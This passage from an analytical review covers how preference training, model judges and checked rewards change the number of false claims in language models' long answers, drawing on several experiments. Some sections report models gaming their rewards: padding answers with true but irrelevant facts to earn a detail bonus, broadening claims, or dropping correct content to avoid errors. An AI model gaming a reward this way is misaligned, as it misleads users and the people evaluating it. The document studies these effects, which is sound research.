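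The detection rate can change too. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, a checker decides whether checking is worthwhile. If catching an error earns the checker 10 points, each check deducts 1 and false alarms deduct nothing, the checker gains points on average only while more than one answer in ten is wrong. As answers improve, the checker has less reason to check, so risking an error benefits the answerer again.

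### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold assumes that the chat model can tell a claim with a 70% chance of being true from one with a 90% chance, which models can do only roughly. In *CalibraRL* (2026), accuracy tended to rise with a model's confidence but generally stayed below it, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that confidence scores for single claims in long answers are good for ranking them but can't be read as probabilities. A model using such scores would rank its claims in roughly the right order but might include too many or too few. Four leading models from 2025 seem to answer too often. In the journal version of the exam paper, Kalai and colleagues told them that declining to answer would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which is equivalent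 to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error. All four would have scored higher by never answering.

*Only Say What You Know* gives a limit on the points lost to such misjudgements when every error counts. If the estimate of $p$ is wrong by at most 0.1, then with $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, the resulting choice scores at most 0.4 points per claim below the best choice. Larger misjudgements can lose more. For example, a model that includes a claim it estimates is 85% likely to be true, when the real figure is 60%, loses 0.6 points on average.

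Raters also judge whole answers, so the preference data don't show which claims helped. Suppose each claim a rater accepts adds 0.05 points to an answer's score on the scale that reward models use. One extra claim then raises the answer's chance of winning from 50% to 51.2%, while ten raise it to 62%. A chat model may therefore learn that more claims generally help long before it learns in which kinds of claim raters notice errors. If so, it could learn to add detail of every kind, including some that lowers its ratings.

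The values of claims may not simply add up, either. A fifth prize in the composer's biography probably interests a rater less than the first, and one obvious error can make the whole biography seem unreliable. Suppose an answer earns one point per claim but gets nothing if the rater notices a single false one. If errors are independent, adding a claim to an answer that already has $k$ claims pays when

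$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{d\,(k+1)}$$

The threshold now rises as the answer gets longer. With full detection, a sixth claim raises the expected rating only if its probability of being true is above 83%, so the chat model again stops at five. With a detection rate of 20%, it stops at eight claims instead of ten, with 1.59 expected errors. Weak checking still leads the model to add false claims, but not every added claim raises the expected rating any more.

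A chat model can also make an uncertain claim broader instead of stating it exactly or leaving it out, as in the method by Goren and colleagues. Suppose "27 April 1949" has a 60% chance of being true and "the late 1940s" has a 95% chance. The exact date earns 1 point and the broad one earns half a point, unless a rater notices that the claim is false, in which case it loses 3 points. If raters notice every false claim, the exact date loses 0.6 points on average and the broad one gains about 0.3. If they notice only 20% of false claims, the exact date gains 0.68 and the broad one 0.47. The exact date earns more on average when raters notice fewer than about 35% of false claims.

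## What preference training does to the number of false claims

If the calculation is right, a rater who likes detail and rarely checks it should train a model to make more false claims. Singhal and colleagues measured how much longer answers become after preference training. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also reports the number of supported and unsupported claims before and after this training.

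Lin and colleagues used Llama-2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 prompts with answers written by people, and on about 1,600 examples of how to score an answer. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and scored them itself on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and dropped pairs with equal scores. This left 18,454 pairs, which they used to train the model with DPO.

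The model in this experiment therefore rated its own answers. It was instructed to award one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering the basics in a useful way, being comprehensive and well organised, and showing expert knowledge without extraneous information. None of the points was for accuracy, and the model scored the answers from memory.

### Counts before and after

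Lin and colleagues tested the model on the 183 biographies that Min and colleagues used, 241 factual prompts from AlpacaEval (Alpaca Fact) and 141 prompts from the FAVA collection. They counted claims with FActScore.

| Before → after DPO | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims per answer | 21.1 → 24.6 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 21.2 → 28.1 |
| Unsupported claims per answer | 26.8 → 35.0 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 25.8 → 26.8 |
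| Precision | 44.7% → 42.3% | 38.6% → 41.6% | 54.4% → 52.9% |
| Average length | 1,221 → 1,494 | 969 → 1,586 | 912 → 1,540 |

Training raised the number of unsupported claims on all three sets, by 31% on biographies, 19% on Alpaca Fact and 4% on FAVA. Each biography contained about eight more unsupported claims than before. Precision moved by three points at most, down on two sets and up on the third, so someone who looked only at precision could miss the increase.

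The share of added claims that had support varied widely between datasets. Biographies gained 3.5 supported and 8.2 unsupported claims, so only 30% of the net increase had support, compared with 44% of the claims the model was making before. The share was 53% on Alpaca Fact and 87% on FAVA, in both cases higher than among the model's earlier claims. FAVA's published precision still fell because it is an average of each answer's precision, which gives short answers as much weight as long ones. Dividing all the supported claims by all the claims gives a rise from 45% to 51%.

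Biographies probably fared worst because many of the 183 people are obscure, and the model soon runs out of facts about them. Lin and colleagues give the example of Marianne McAndrew, an actress with few well-known roles. Before DPO, the model wrote a fairly short biography of her; afterwards, it wrote a detailed one with many errors. For Ji Sung, a much better-known actor, it wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies both before and after DPO.

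Only part of the extra length came from extra claims. Biographies grew by 22% in length and 24% in claims, but answers on FAVA became 69% longer with only 17% more claims, and answers on Alpaca Fact became 64% longer with 26% more claims. A word count would have greatly overstated how many new chances of error the training added on FAVA and Alpaca Fact. The paper doesn't give a unit for length, but characters would fit, since 1,221 characters is around 200 words, and 48 claims in 200 words is close to what Min and colleagues found for ChatGPT.

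In a second run, this training again added many unsupported claims to biographies but had little effect on the other sets. The run used the same kind of self-scored pairs but started from a differently fine-tuned model. Unsupported claims in biographies rose from 19.5 to 28.7, a larger increase than in the first run. On Alpaca Fact they rose only from 27.7 to 28.8. On FAVA they fell from 22.4 to 22.0, so the rise of 1.0 in the first run could easily be chance.

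### Adding pairs chosen for accuracy

Lin and colleagues built a second kind of preference data. For prompts that called for facts, a checking program similar to FActScore measured the precision of each model answer. The answer with the highest precision became the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. They discarded a pair if the judge's scores for the two answers were more than half a point apart, so that the answers would differ mainly in accuracy. This left 3,315 factuality pairs.

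The table shows supported and unsupported claims per answer. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval to those of the model trained only on the judge's pairs.

| Training | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 | 27.1% |
| Judge's pairs | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 50.0% |
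| Factuality pairs | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 | 40.8% |
| Both kinds | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 | 51.7% |

After training on both kinds of pairs, the biographies had an average of 30.3 unsupported claims. That is 4.7 fewer than with the judge's pairs alone, which had added 8.2, and supported claims fell by only 0.9. On the other two sets, unsupported claims fell slightly below their level before DPO, and most of the gain in supported claims remained. GPT-4 Turbo rated these answers as highly as the ones from the judge's pairs alone. Most of the added errors were therefore not necessary for the added facts or the higher ratings.

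The experiment looks like good evidence for the limited-checking hypothesis, since the judge's preferences stayed in the data and checking removed much of the harm. But each DPO run drew 32,000 pairs, with repetition, and the combined run drew equally from the two kinds, so the model trained on the judge's choices only half as often. Some of the improvement may come from this reduction.

The errors that remained in the biographies are also hard to interpret, because they could reflect the judge's preference for detail, the checking program's mistakes, or both. The program was poor. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors it found, the ranking correlated at only 0.34 with one based on human annotations. They tried to improve the program by having it skip sentences that need no checking, such as "Of course", but the model that selected those sentences made too many mistakes.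 Training on the resulting pairs left 36.8 unsupported claims per biography, more than training with no factuality pairs.

Training on the factuality pairs alone shows that longer answers need not contain more errors. Answers on FAVA grew from 912 to 1,104 characters (if characters are the unit), while unsupported claims fell from 25.8 to 15.9 and total claims fell from 47 to about 36. Judging by the two models' win rates against the same opponent, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new answers to those from before DPO more often than not.

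### What a model judge shows about human raters

The judge in this experiment was close to the worst case in the calculation. It was told to reward coverage and expertise, was not told to penalise errors, and could not look anything up. Lin and colleagues therefore showed that training on such a judge's preferences can add many false claims to biographies, but they did not show that people judge answers this way.

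Human raters differ from this judge in ways that could change the result in either direction. People sometimes look things up, and developers usually tell them to consider accuracy. Comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people also dislike padding more than reward models do. But the crowdworkers that Hosking and colleagues hired to look for errors found only about a fifth as many faulty answers as the researchers did, so raters like them may not be very different from one who never checks.

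The experiment can't separate the two hypotheses either, because the judge had no reason to mark down an error even if it noticed one.

The only model in the paper that learned from large-scale human ratings is Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta made from the same starting model. It made 23.4 supported and 43.6 unsupported claims per biography, only 2.3 more supported claims but 16.8 more unsupported ones than the fine-tuned model that Lin and colleagues started from. It also made the most unsupported claims on the other two sets (36.4 on Alpaca Fact and 31.3 on FAVA). GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless preferred its answers to those of the model trained on the judge's pairs 66.2% of the time.

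These figures would be expected if human ratings had the same effect as the judge's scores, or a stronger one. But the paper has no results for Llama-2-Chat from before it learned from ratings, and Meta used its own fine-tuning data, its own reward models and separate safety training. Any of these differences could have added unsupported claims. The data for the first stage of fine-tuning mattered a great deal in the paper's own experiments.

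### Training on facts the model does not know

Unsupported claims had nearly doubled before preference training began. When Lin and colleagues gave the original Llama-2 70B five sample biographies in its prompt and asked for another, it made 15.3 supported and 13.5 unsupported claims. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, it made 21.1 supported and 26.8 unsupported claims, an increase of 13.3 unsupported claims, compared with 8.2 from DPO. Some of the increase may reflect length, because the sample biographies would have influenced how much the original model wrote.

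Another explanation, from Lin and colleagues, is that fine-tuning rewards a model for producing details it never learned. If someone writes a brief history of coffee as a training example, it will include dates and places, some of which the model doesn't know. The model can't acquire much knowledge from a few thousand examples, but it can easily learn where a good answer includes a date, and it will then supply one whether or not it knows the right one.

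To test this, the researchers replaced the human answers to the 1,013 factual prompts with the original model's own answers and kept the human answers to all other prompts. Unsupported claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while supported claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. GPT-4 Turbo slightly preferred the new model (51.2%). Nearly all the false claims that disappeared had therefore contributed to neither accuracy nor the rating. The human answers may also have differed from the model's in style and coverage, so unfamiliar facts are probably not the whole explanation.

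A smaller pilot experiment with Llama-2 7B shows how strong this effect can become in preference training. The researchers had the model write biographies with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved by search, and those written with the passages were much more accurate. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies to the ones written without passages.

| Llama-2 7B | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
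|---|---|---|
| Original model without search | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original model with search | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Then DPO, choosing the more accurate of its own biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuned on search-assisted biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Then DPO, choosing search-assisted biographies over its own | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last row of the table shows the worst result, although the training pairs mostly rewarded the more accurate biography. After DPO, the model made 11.2 more unsupported claims and slightly fewer supported ones. It had no search tool during the test, so it could copy the style of a search-assisted biography but not the knowledge in it. The search-assisted biographies contained fewer claims on average than the model's own (34.5 compared with 36.4). Their claims were perhaps more specific, but the paper doesn't measure that.

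Neither hypothesis about raters covers this third possible cause of false claims. A rater who checked every claim in the pilot's pairs and judged only accuracy would usually have chosen the search-assisted biography, and the training would have done the same damage. A possible remedy is to have the model itself write both biographies in each pair. In the fourth row, where this was done, choosing the more accurate biography raised the number of supported claims and lowered the number of unsupported ones.

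In the main experiment, both answers in every pair came from the model being trained, so unfamiliar facts can hardly explain why DPO raised the unsupported claims in biographies from 26.8 to 35.0. The judge's choices are a much better explanation. However, preference data often contain answers by other models or by people, and training on such data with DPO could increase false claims for both reasons at once. An increase after that kind of training would therefore be weak evidence that the raters had chosen badly.

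### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar details

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that unfamiliar facts can also mislead a reward model. They claim more generally that a model asked a question beyond its knowledge defaults to whatever response worked best for the unfamiliar examples in its training.

They first tested this on Llama-2 7B with short questions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D, and made sure that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model then increasingly chose B or C on new unfamiliar questions. In another, they labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model learned to say this when a new question was unfamiliar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random,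 the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

They also trained the model by reinforcement learning with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if "I don't know" also scored −3, and declined more often if that answer scored 0. Both results match the threshold calculation.

A reward model can fall back on a default in the same way. Kang and colleagues trained one to judge whether answers were correct. When it couldn't assess a new answer, it gave a high score if all the unfamiliar answers in its training data had been correct and a low score if they had all been wrong.

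They then applied this to biographies and to plot summaries of books and films. The reward was 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a claim should be worth making only if it has at least a 60% chance of being true. FActScore was too slow to run throughout reinforcement learning, so they used it to label a set of answers and trained reward models to predict the labels. They trained a "standard" reward model on answers by GPT-3.5 and a "conservative" one on answers by Llama-2 7B, which was also the base model for both reward models and the chat model.

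The source of the answers matters because GPT-3.5's answers about obscure people contain true details that Llama-2 7B never learned. The labels reward these details, so the standard reward model is trained on many unfamiliar details that are true. Llama-2 7B mostly gets details wrong when it writes about unfamiliar subjects, so the conservative reward model learns to give unfamiliar details lower rewards. In tests, the standard model greatly overestimated the reward for answers on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not.

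| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reward models led to about the same number of true claims but different numbers of false ones. The conservative reward model also made answers less specific when the subject was obscure. The fine-tuned model's summary of the film *The Whales of August* named a town and both main characters, while the conservatively trained model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

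The standard reward model gave credit for invented details even though the same checker had checked every claim in its training labels and every false claim had lowered the score. The model had to predict the result of a check that it could not carry out. A developer could therefore pay people to check every claim in its preference data and still train on a reward that detects few of the false claims about obscure subjects. Running the checker on each new answer during training avoids this problem, but Kang and colleagues found that too slow.

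Some of the standard reward model's mistakes in this comparison may come from a difference in style rather than from unfamiliar facts. GPT-3.5's answers also differ in style from Llama-2 7B's, and a reward model is usually less accurate on text unlike its training data. The experiments with short questions don't have this problem, because the researchers changed only the labels on the unfamiliar examples.

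### Training on corrected answers

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported nearly the opposite of the main result in *FLAME*. Two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, made fewer errors after training with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 questions they had selected as likely to produce hallucinations.

| Before → after training | Alpaca: answers with a false claim | Alpaca: false claims | Vicuna: answers with a false claim | Vicuna: false claims |
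|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.6% → 67.0% | 30.9% → 28.3% | 72.6% → 70.9% | 27.8% → 25.9% |
| Finance | 73.4% → 70.1% | 29.0% → 28.7% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 25.3% → 23.9% |
| Science | 48.0% → 47.0% | 13.2% → 13.8% | 49.5% → 48.5% | 13.8% → 13.5% |
| Education | 78.8% → 64.0% | 28.9% → 26.3% | 70.8% → 68.3% | 27.6% → 25.4% |
| General knowledge | 65.3% → 55.3% | 29.0% → 25.0% | 64.5% → 53.8% | 30.3% → 25.8% |

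The only figure that got worse was the share of false claims in Alpaca's answers about science. Li and colleagues add that the answers became more concise and contained less irrelevant material. In Alpaca's answers about education, the share of false claims fell by 9%, but the share of answers with at least one false claim fell by 19%, as one would expect if the answers also made fewer claims.

Li and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the preferences came from GPT-4. One of the small models answered a question, and GPT-4 listed all the false claims it could find. GPT-4 then rewrote the answer, stopping when it found no more errors or after five rewrites. In every pair, the corrected version was preferred to the original. An ordinary rater compares two answers that differ in many ways and may well choose the less accurate one because it is more detailed.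 In these pairs, the preferred answer never had more errors, as far as GPT-4 could tell, and there was no separate reward for detail.

The results of Li and colleagues don't contradict those of Lin and colleagues, who trained on the choices of a judge that had reason to favour fuller answers and didn't check them. Li and colleagues trained on pairs in which the checked answer always won. Together, the results suggest that preference training can raise or lower the number of false claims, depending on what separates the winning answers from the losing ones. The studies differ both in whether answers were checked and in whether detail was rewarded, so they don't show which of these made the difference.

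The corrected answers must also have contained facts that the small models didn't know, and such facts did great damage in the 7B pilot. The outcomes may have differed because DPO trained the pilot model to reproduce the search-assisted biographies directly, whereas Li and colleagues used the corrected answers only to train a reward model. Their chat model then wrote its own answers and learned from the reward model's scores. They also started each reward model from the same model they were going to train, so that the two would have the same knowledge. This resembles Kang and colleagues' method, although the corrected answers came from GPT-4.

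The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4 used its own knowledge both to correct the training answers and to judge the final ones. If that knowledge contained an error, training would reward the small models for repeating it, and GPT-4 would then mark it as true. GPT-4's judgements matched those of human annotators for 92% to 95% of the answers they compared, so such errors are unlikely to explain the largest gains, but they could explain several of the smaller ones.

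### Evidence from newer models

All of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and many findings from that period no longer hold. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, and 22% had persisted or become stronger.

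Model judges' preference for longer answers is weaker in recent models, and so is the tendency to hallucinate about niche subjects. A developer who used a recent model as a judge would therefore probably reward length less than one who used a judge from 2023, but would still reward it to some extent. The finding about length concerns how models judge answers, so it doesn't show how much longer a model's answers become when it trains on those judgements.

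Fabricated citations have largely disappeared. A 2023 study found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to newer models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a work, though some others still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the best current models as at or close to zero. Citations are very specific claims, so this decline shows that specificity doesn't have to lead to errors. They are also unusually easy to check, because a catalogue search can show whether a work exists. If the limited-checking hypothesis is right, errors of this kind should disappear first, but newer models also know more, which could have produced the same result.

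The newest models are difficult to compare with older ones on long answers in general. OpenAI's figures for o3 and gpt-5-thinking covered both correct and incorrect claims. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports performance in cases that users flagged, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). These cases have the advantage of coming from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice. A wrong birth date in the fourth paragraph of a biography may never become a test case, so scores on this test could improve while the errors that matter most here go largely unmeasured.

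Developers also seem to want shorter output than they once did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". This claim is about efficiency, and the tokens saved may not come from the final answer.

Shorter answers may also pack more into each sentence. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that leading models overuse several constructions that slow readers down, including rare word sequences and nouns turned into verbs. The effect was smaller in essays and differed between models. The researchers think that training on mathematics, code and reasoning favours dense text over text that is easy to follow, according to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026). They studied readability, not accuracy, and their explanation is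 an interpretation that developers have not confirmed.

If they are right, the length of an answer is becoming a worse guide to the number of claims in it. In the experiments with Llama-2, answers to some prompts became two thirds longer but made only about a fifth more claims. A newer model could instead fit forty claims about the composer into half the space. A rater would then have just as many claims to check, in sentences that are harder to read.

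## Experiments that reward detail with and without checking

The model judge in *FLAME* rewarded coverage without checking whether the claims were true, so either the reward or the lack of checking could have caused the extra false claims. A better test checks every claim and varies only the size of the reward for detail. Chen and colleagues did this with a small open model.

### A checked reward that pays for detail

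Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta. They first taught it to reason before answering by fine-tuning it on the most precise of its own answers. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 factual questions, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. A faster version of VeriScore checked each answer in under five seconds. If an answer made $T$ claims and $S$ of them had support, its reward was

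$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

The first term is almost the same as factual precision, and the added 1 avoids division by zero. The second term rewards supported claims, but each one adds less than the one before. In the third term, $W$ is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ is the weight on detail, and $\mu$ is the weight on the judge's preference. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of −1.

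An unsupported claim earns nothing from the first two terms and lowers the first. The detail term can still make a doubtful claim worth the risk, because the claim may turn out to have support. Ignoring $W$, adding a claim with probability $p$ of having support raises the expected reward when

$$p > \frac{S}{T+1} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\,(T+2)\log\frac{S+2}{S+1}}$$

For an answer with 29 supported and 11 unsupported claims, the threshold is about 71% when $\lambda$ is 0 and about 62% when $\lambda$ is 0.1 (with natural logarithms). The detail term lowers the threshold even though the checker evaluates every claim.

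Setting $\lambda$ to 0 doesn't completely remove the reward for detail. Amatya, Setty and colleagues point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) that the first term rises with the number of claims if precision stays the same. At 70% precision, an answer with ten claims scores 0.64 and one with sixty scores 0.69.

The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

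| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| $\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

With $\lambda$ at 0, training halved the number of unsupported claims and raised the number of supported ones by 23%. Some of this improvement came from the fine-tuning that preceded the checked reward. That fine-tuning raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5.

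The comparison between the second and fourth rows is cleaner because only $\lambda$ differs. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased unsupported claims by 57% and supported claims by 52%, while precision barely changed. The same checker judged every claim in both runs, so unnoticed errors are a poor explanation for the rise in unsupported claims, and the larger reward for detail was enough to cause it.

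However, the net increase was 15.2 supported and 6.2 unsupported claims, so 71% of the added claims had support, almost the same share as before. Even with the strongest reward for detail, the model made fewer unsupported claims than the original model and nearly twice as many supported ones.

### True claims that don't answer the question

The added claims stayed reliable partly because a model can earn the detail reward with safe facts nobody asked for. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then giving many correct facts about immigration law. When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and detail but left out the judge's preference, the model's win rate fell to 36.9%. The model had raised both precision and detail by adding general statements that were true but less relevant.

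The judge's preference reduced this problem but didn't remove it. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the win rate was still below 50%, so some of the 15 extra supported claims were probably padding too.

Some of the trained model's claims also seem to be broader than the original model's. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a founder, gave an exact founding date of 26 April 1738 and listed over 170,000 emergency department visits a year. The trained model wrote that the hospital began as an almshouse in 1736, named no founder and called the emergency department one of the busiest in the city. Chen and colleagues didn't measure specificity, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in unsupported claims came from broader claims.

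Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. Amatya and colleagues repeated it with about a tenth of the training steps, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. They say this shorter run does not test the method as a whole. *Only Say What You Know* reports that reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward raised the average F1@K of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0 but barely changed the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The large gains may therefore depend on the model.

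Amatya and colleagues also tested VeriScore's accuracy. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Few of the claims it accepts are false, which is what a test of full checking needs. But perhaps a third of the claims it marks "unsupported" are actually supported, so the counts of 10.8 and 17.0 are probably too high, and a reward based on VeriScore also discourages some true details.

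### The same preference data with and without checked examples

An older experiment by Huang and Chen comes close to comparing training with and without checking. They trained the small model Gemma-2B on general preference data, in which a model had rated answers for overall quality, mixed with data in which a checker had assessed every claim. A checked answer counted as good if its F1@100 was above 0.75, and a sentence counted as good only if every claim in it had support. They also ran one round of training without the checked data.

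Huang and Chen report precision and F1@100 for each version, but give the number of claims only for the first and last. The other counts below are estimates from the F1 formula.

| Gemma-2B on LongFact | Supported | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 52 | 15 | 77.4% |
| General data only, one round | about 68 | about 29 | 69.9% |
| General and checked data, one round | about 76 | about 21 | 78.4% |
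| General and checked data, three rounds | 108 | 28 | 79.6% |

After one round, both versions made about 97 claims per answer. The number of unsupported claims roughly doubled without the checked data but rose by only about six with it. The version with the checked data also made more supported claims. So the checked data removed more than half of the increase without shortening the answers, as the limited-checking hypothesis predicts.

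But after three rounds with checking, the model made almost as many unsupported claims as it had after one round without checking. The number had nearly doubled since the start, even though precision had risen slightly. This could happen because the starting model's F1@100 was 0.62, so a new claim raised the expected score if it had more than about a 31% chance of being supported. The checked data therefore rewarded some claims that were probably unsupported.

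The two one-round versions differ in more than checking, because the version with checked data also used its own prompts and sentence-level training. The benefit still seems real. Amatya and colleagues tested Huang and Chen's released Llama-3-8B, a larger model trained in the same way. It made about as many claims as the original model but 19% fewer unsupported ones. When they retrained Gemma-2B without the general data, its F1@100 fell.

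### Rewarding coverage alone

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards for coverage and support, both separately and combined. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash listed the points that a good answer to each question should cover. One reward scored only coverage of these points, with no penalty for unsupported claims. Another gave 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. A combined reward gave up to 0.5 for full support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for beating an answer by the original model.

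Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were trained on the same 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. Each factual sentence counted as one claim.

| Reward | Qwen: claims | Qwen: fully supported answers | DeepSeek: claims | DeepSeek: fully supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.0 | 21.4% | 19.4 | 20.6% |
| Support only | 11.7 | 41.2% | 8.6 | 51.2% |
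| Coverage only | 36.0 | 9.7% | 34.5 | 14.9% |
| Combined | 24.9 | 27.3% | 17.8 | 38.2% |

The share of fully supported answers falls as answers make more claims, even if each claim is just as reliable, so a lower share after rewarding coverage doesn't by itself show that Qwen's claims became less reliable. By the earlier formula for independent errors, if a share $G$ of answers with $n$ claims each is fully supported, each claim is supported with probability $G^{1/n}$. For Qwen this gives 0.91 for the original model, 0.94 after rewarding coverage and 0.93 after rewarding support. At the original model's 0.91, only about 3% of the coverage-trained model's 36-claim answers would have been fully supported.

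The number of unsupported claims probably still rose. The same calculation gives about 1.5 per answer for the original Qwen model, 2.3 after rewarding coverage and 0.9 after rewarding support. For DeepSeek, the figures are 1.5, 1.9 and 0.6. Rewarding coverage without checking therefore seems to have increased unsupported claims because the answers made more claims overall, each about as reliable as before.

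These figures are rough because the published ones are averages over four very different tests and two model judges, and taking the root of an average doesn't give the average support per claim. In one test, the models wrote biographies from memory, and after training with any of the rewards, none or almost none of Qwen's answers were fully supported. In two others, the models had a text to work from, which makes them less likely to run out of facts. The pattern is the same in each of the three tests other than the biographies, with implied support per claim rising from 0.92 to 0.95, from 0.93 to 0.95 and from 0.89 to 0.92.

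Errors also cluster, so the formula, which treats them as independent, overestimates how reliable claims are. Figures in an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), show by how much. On questions about a supplied document, the model MiMo-7B made 14.2 claims per answer, and 35.0% of its answers were fully supported. The formula implies that 93% of its claims were supported, but only 85.2% were. If errors were independent, that rate would have left only about 10% of answers fully supported. The real number of unsupported claims in the Qwen and DeepSeek experiments may therefore be about twice the estimates or more.

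The combined reward did better than either part alone in one important respect. With it, the Qwen model made more claims than the original and gave a larger share of fully supported answers. The DeepSeek model made slightly fewer claims than before but covered more of the listed points (46% compared with 36%). So a reward can encourage fuller answers without reducing the share that are fully supported, as long as it also rewards support.

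### Models that avoid errors by saying less

Rewarding support alone has the opposite problem, since a model can avoid errors by leaving things out. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. In creative writing, the original Qwen model won 20.8% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, but only 10.8% after training on support alone.

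The 2025 paper shows how much true information answers can lose. Its reward was 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise, minus at most 0.2 for an uninformative answer and 0.2 for formatting errors. Extra detail could gain at most 0.2, so it was worth adding only if it lowered the chance of a fully supported answer by less than 20 percentage points. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct gives the following results for Qwen3-4B.

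| Before → after training | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Biographies from memory | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

On the first two sets, the model lost about three correct claims for every incorrect one it avoided. Someone who needs a complete answer might reasonably prefer the original model. The biographies improved in both respects, even though the trained model declined about 30% of those questions. Most of what it wrote about these people before training was false, so declining lost few correct claims.

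Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of restoring detail. One rewarded answers that a model judge rated more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This did not noticeably increase the number of claims. The other rewarded the number of claims, supported or not, relative to the original answer. Answers became longer late in training, but accuracy on all three sets was the lowest of any version. If accuracy meant the share of answers with no errors, part of this drop came from length alone, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

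Rewarding only supported detail doesn't help much if the bonus is too small. In the 2026 experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried adding $0.1\log(1+S)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims, and a small reward for the judge's preference to the all-or-nothing reward. The DeepSeek model still made only 8.9 claims per answer. Going from 9 to 19 supported claims would have raised its reward by about 0.07, so a drop of seven percentage points in its chance of a flawless answer would have cancelled the gain.

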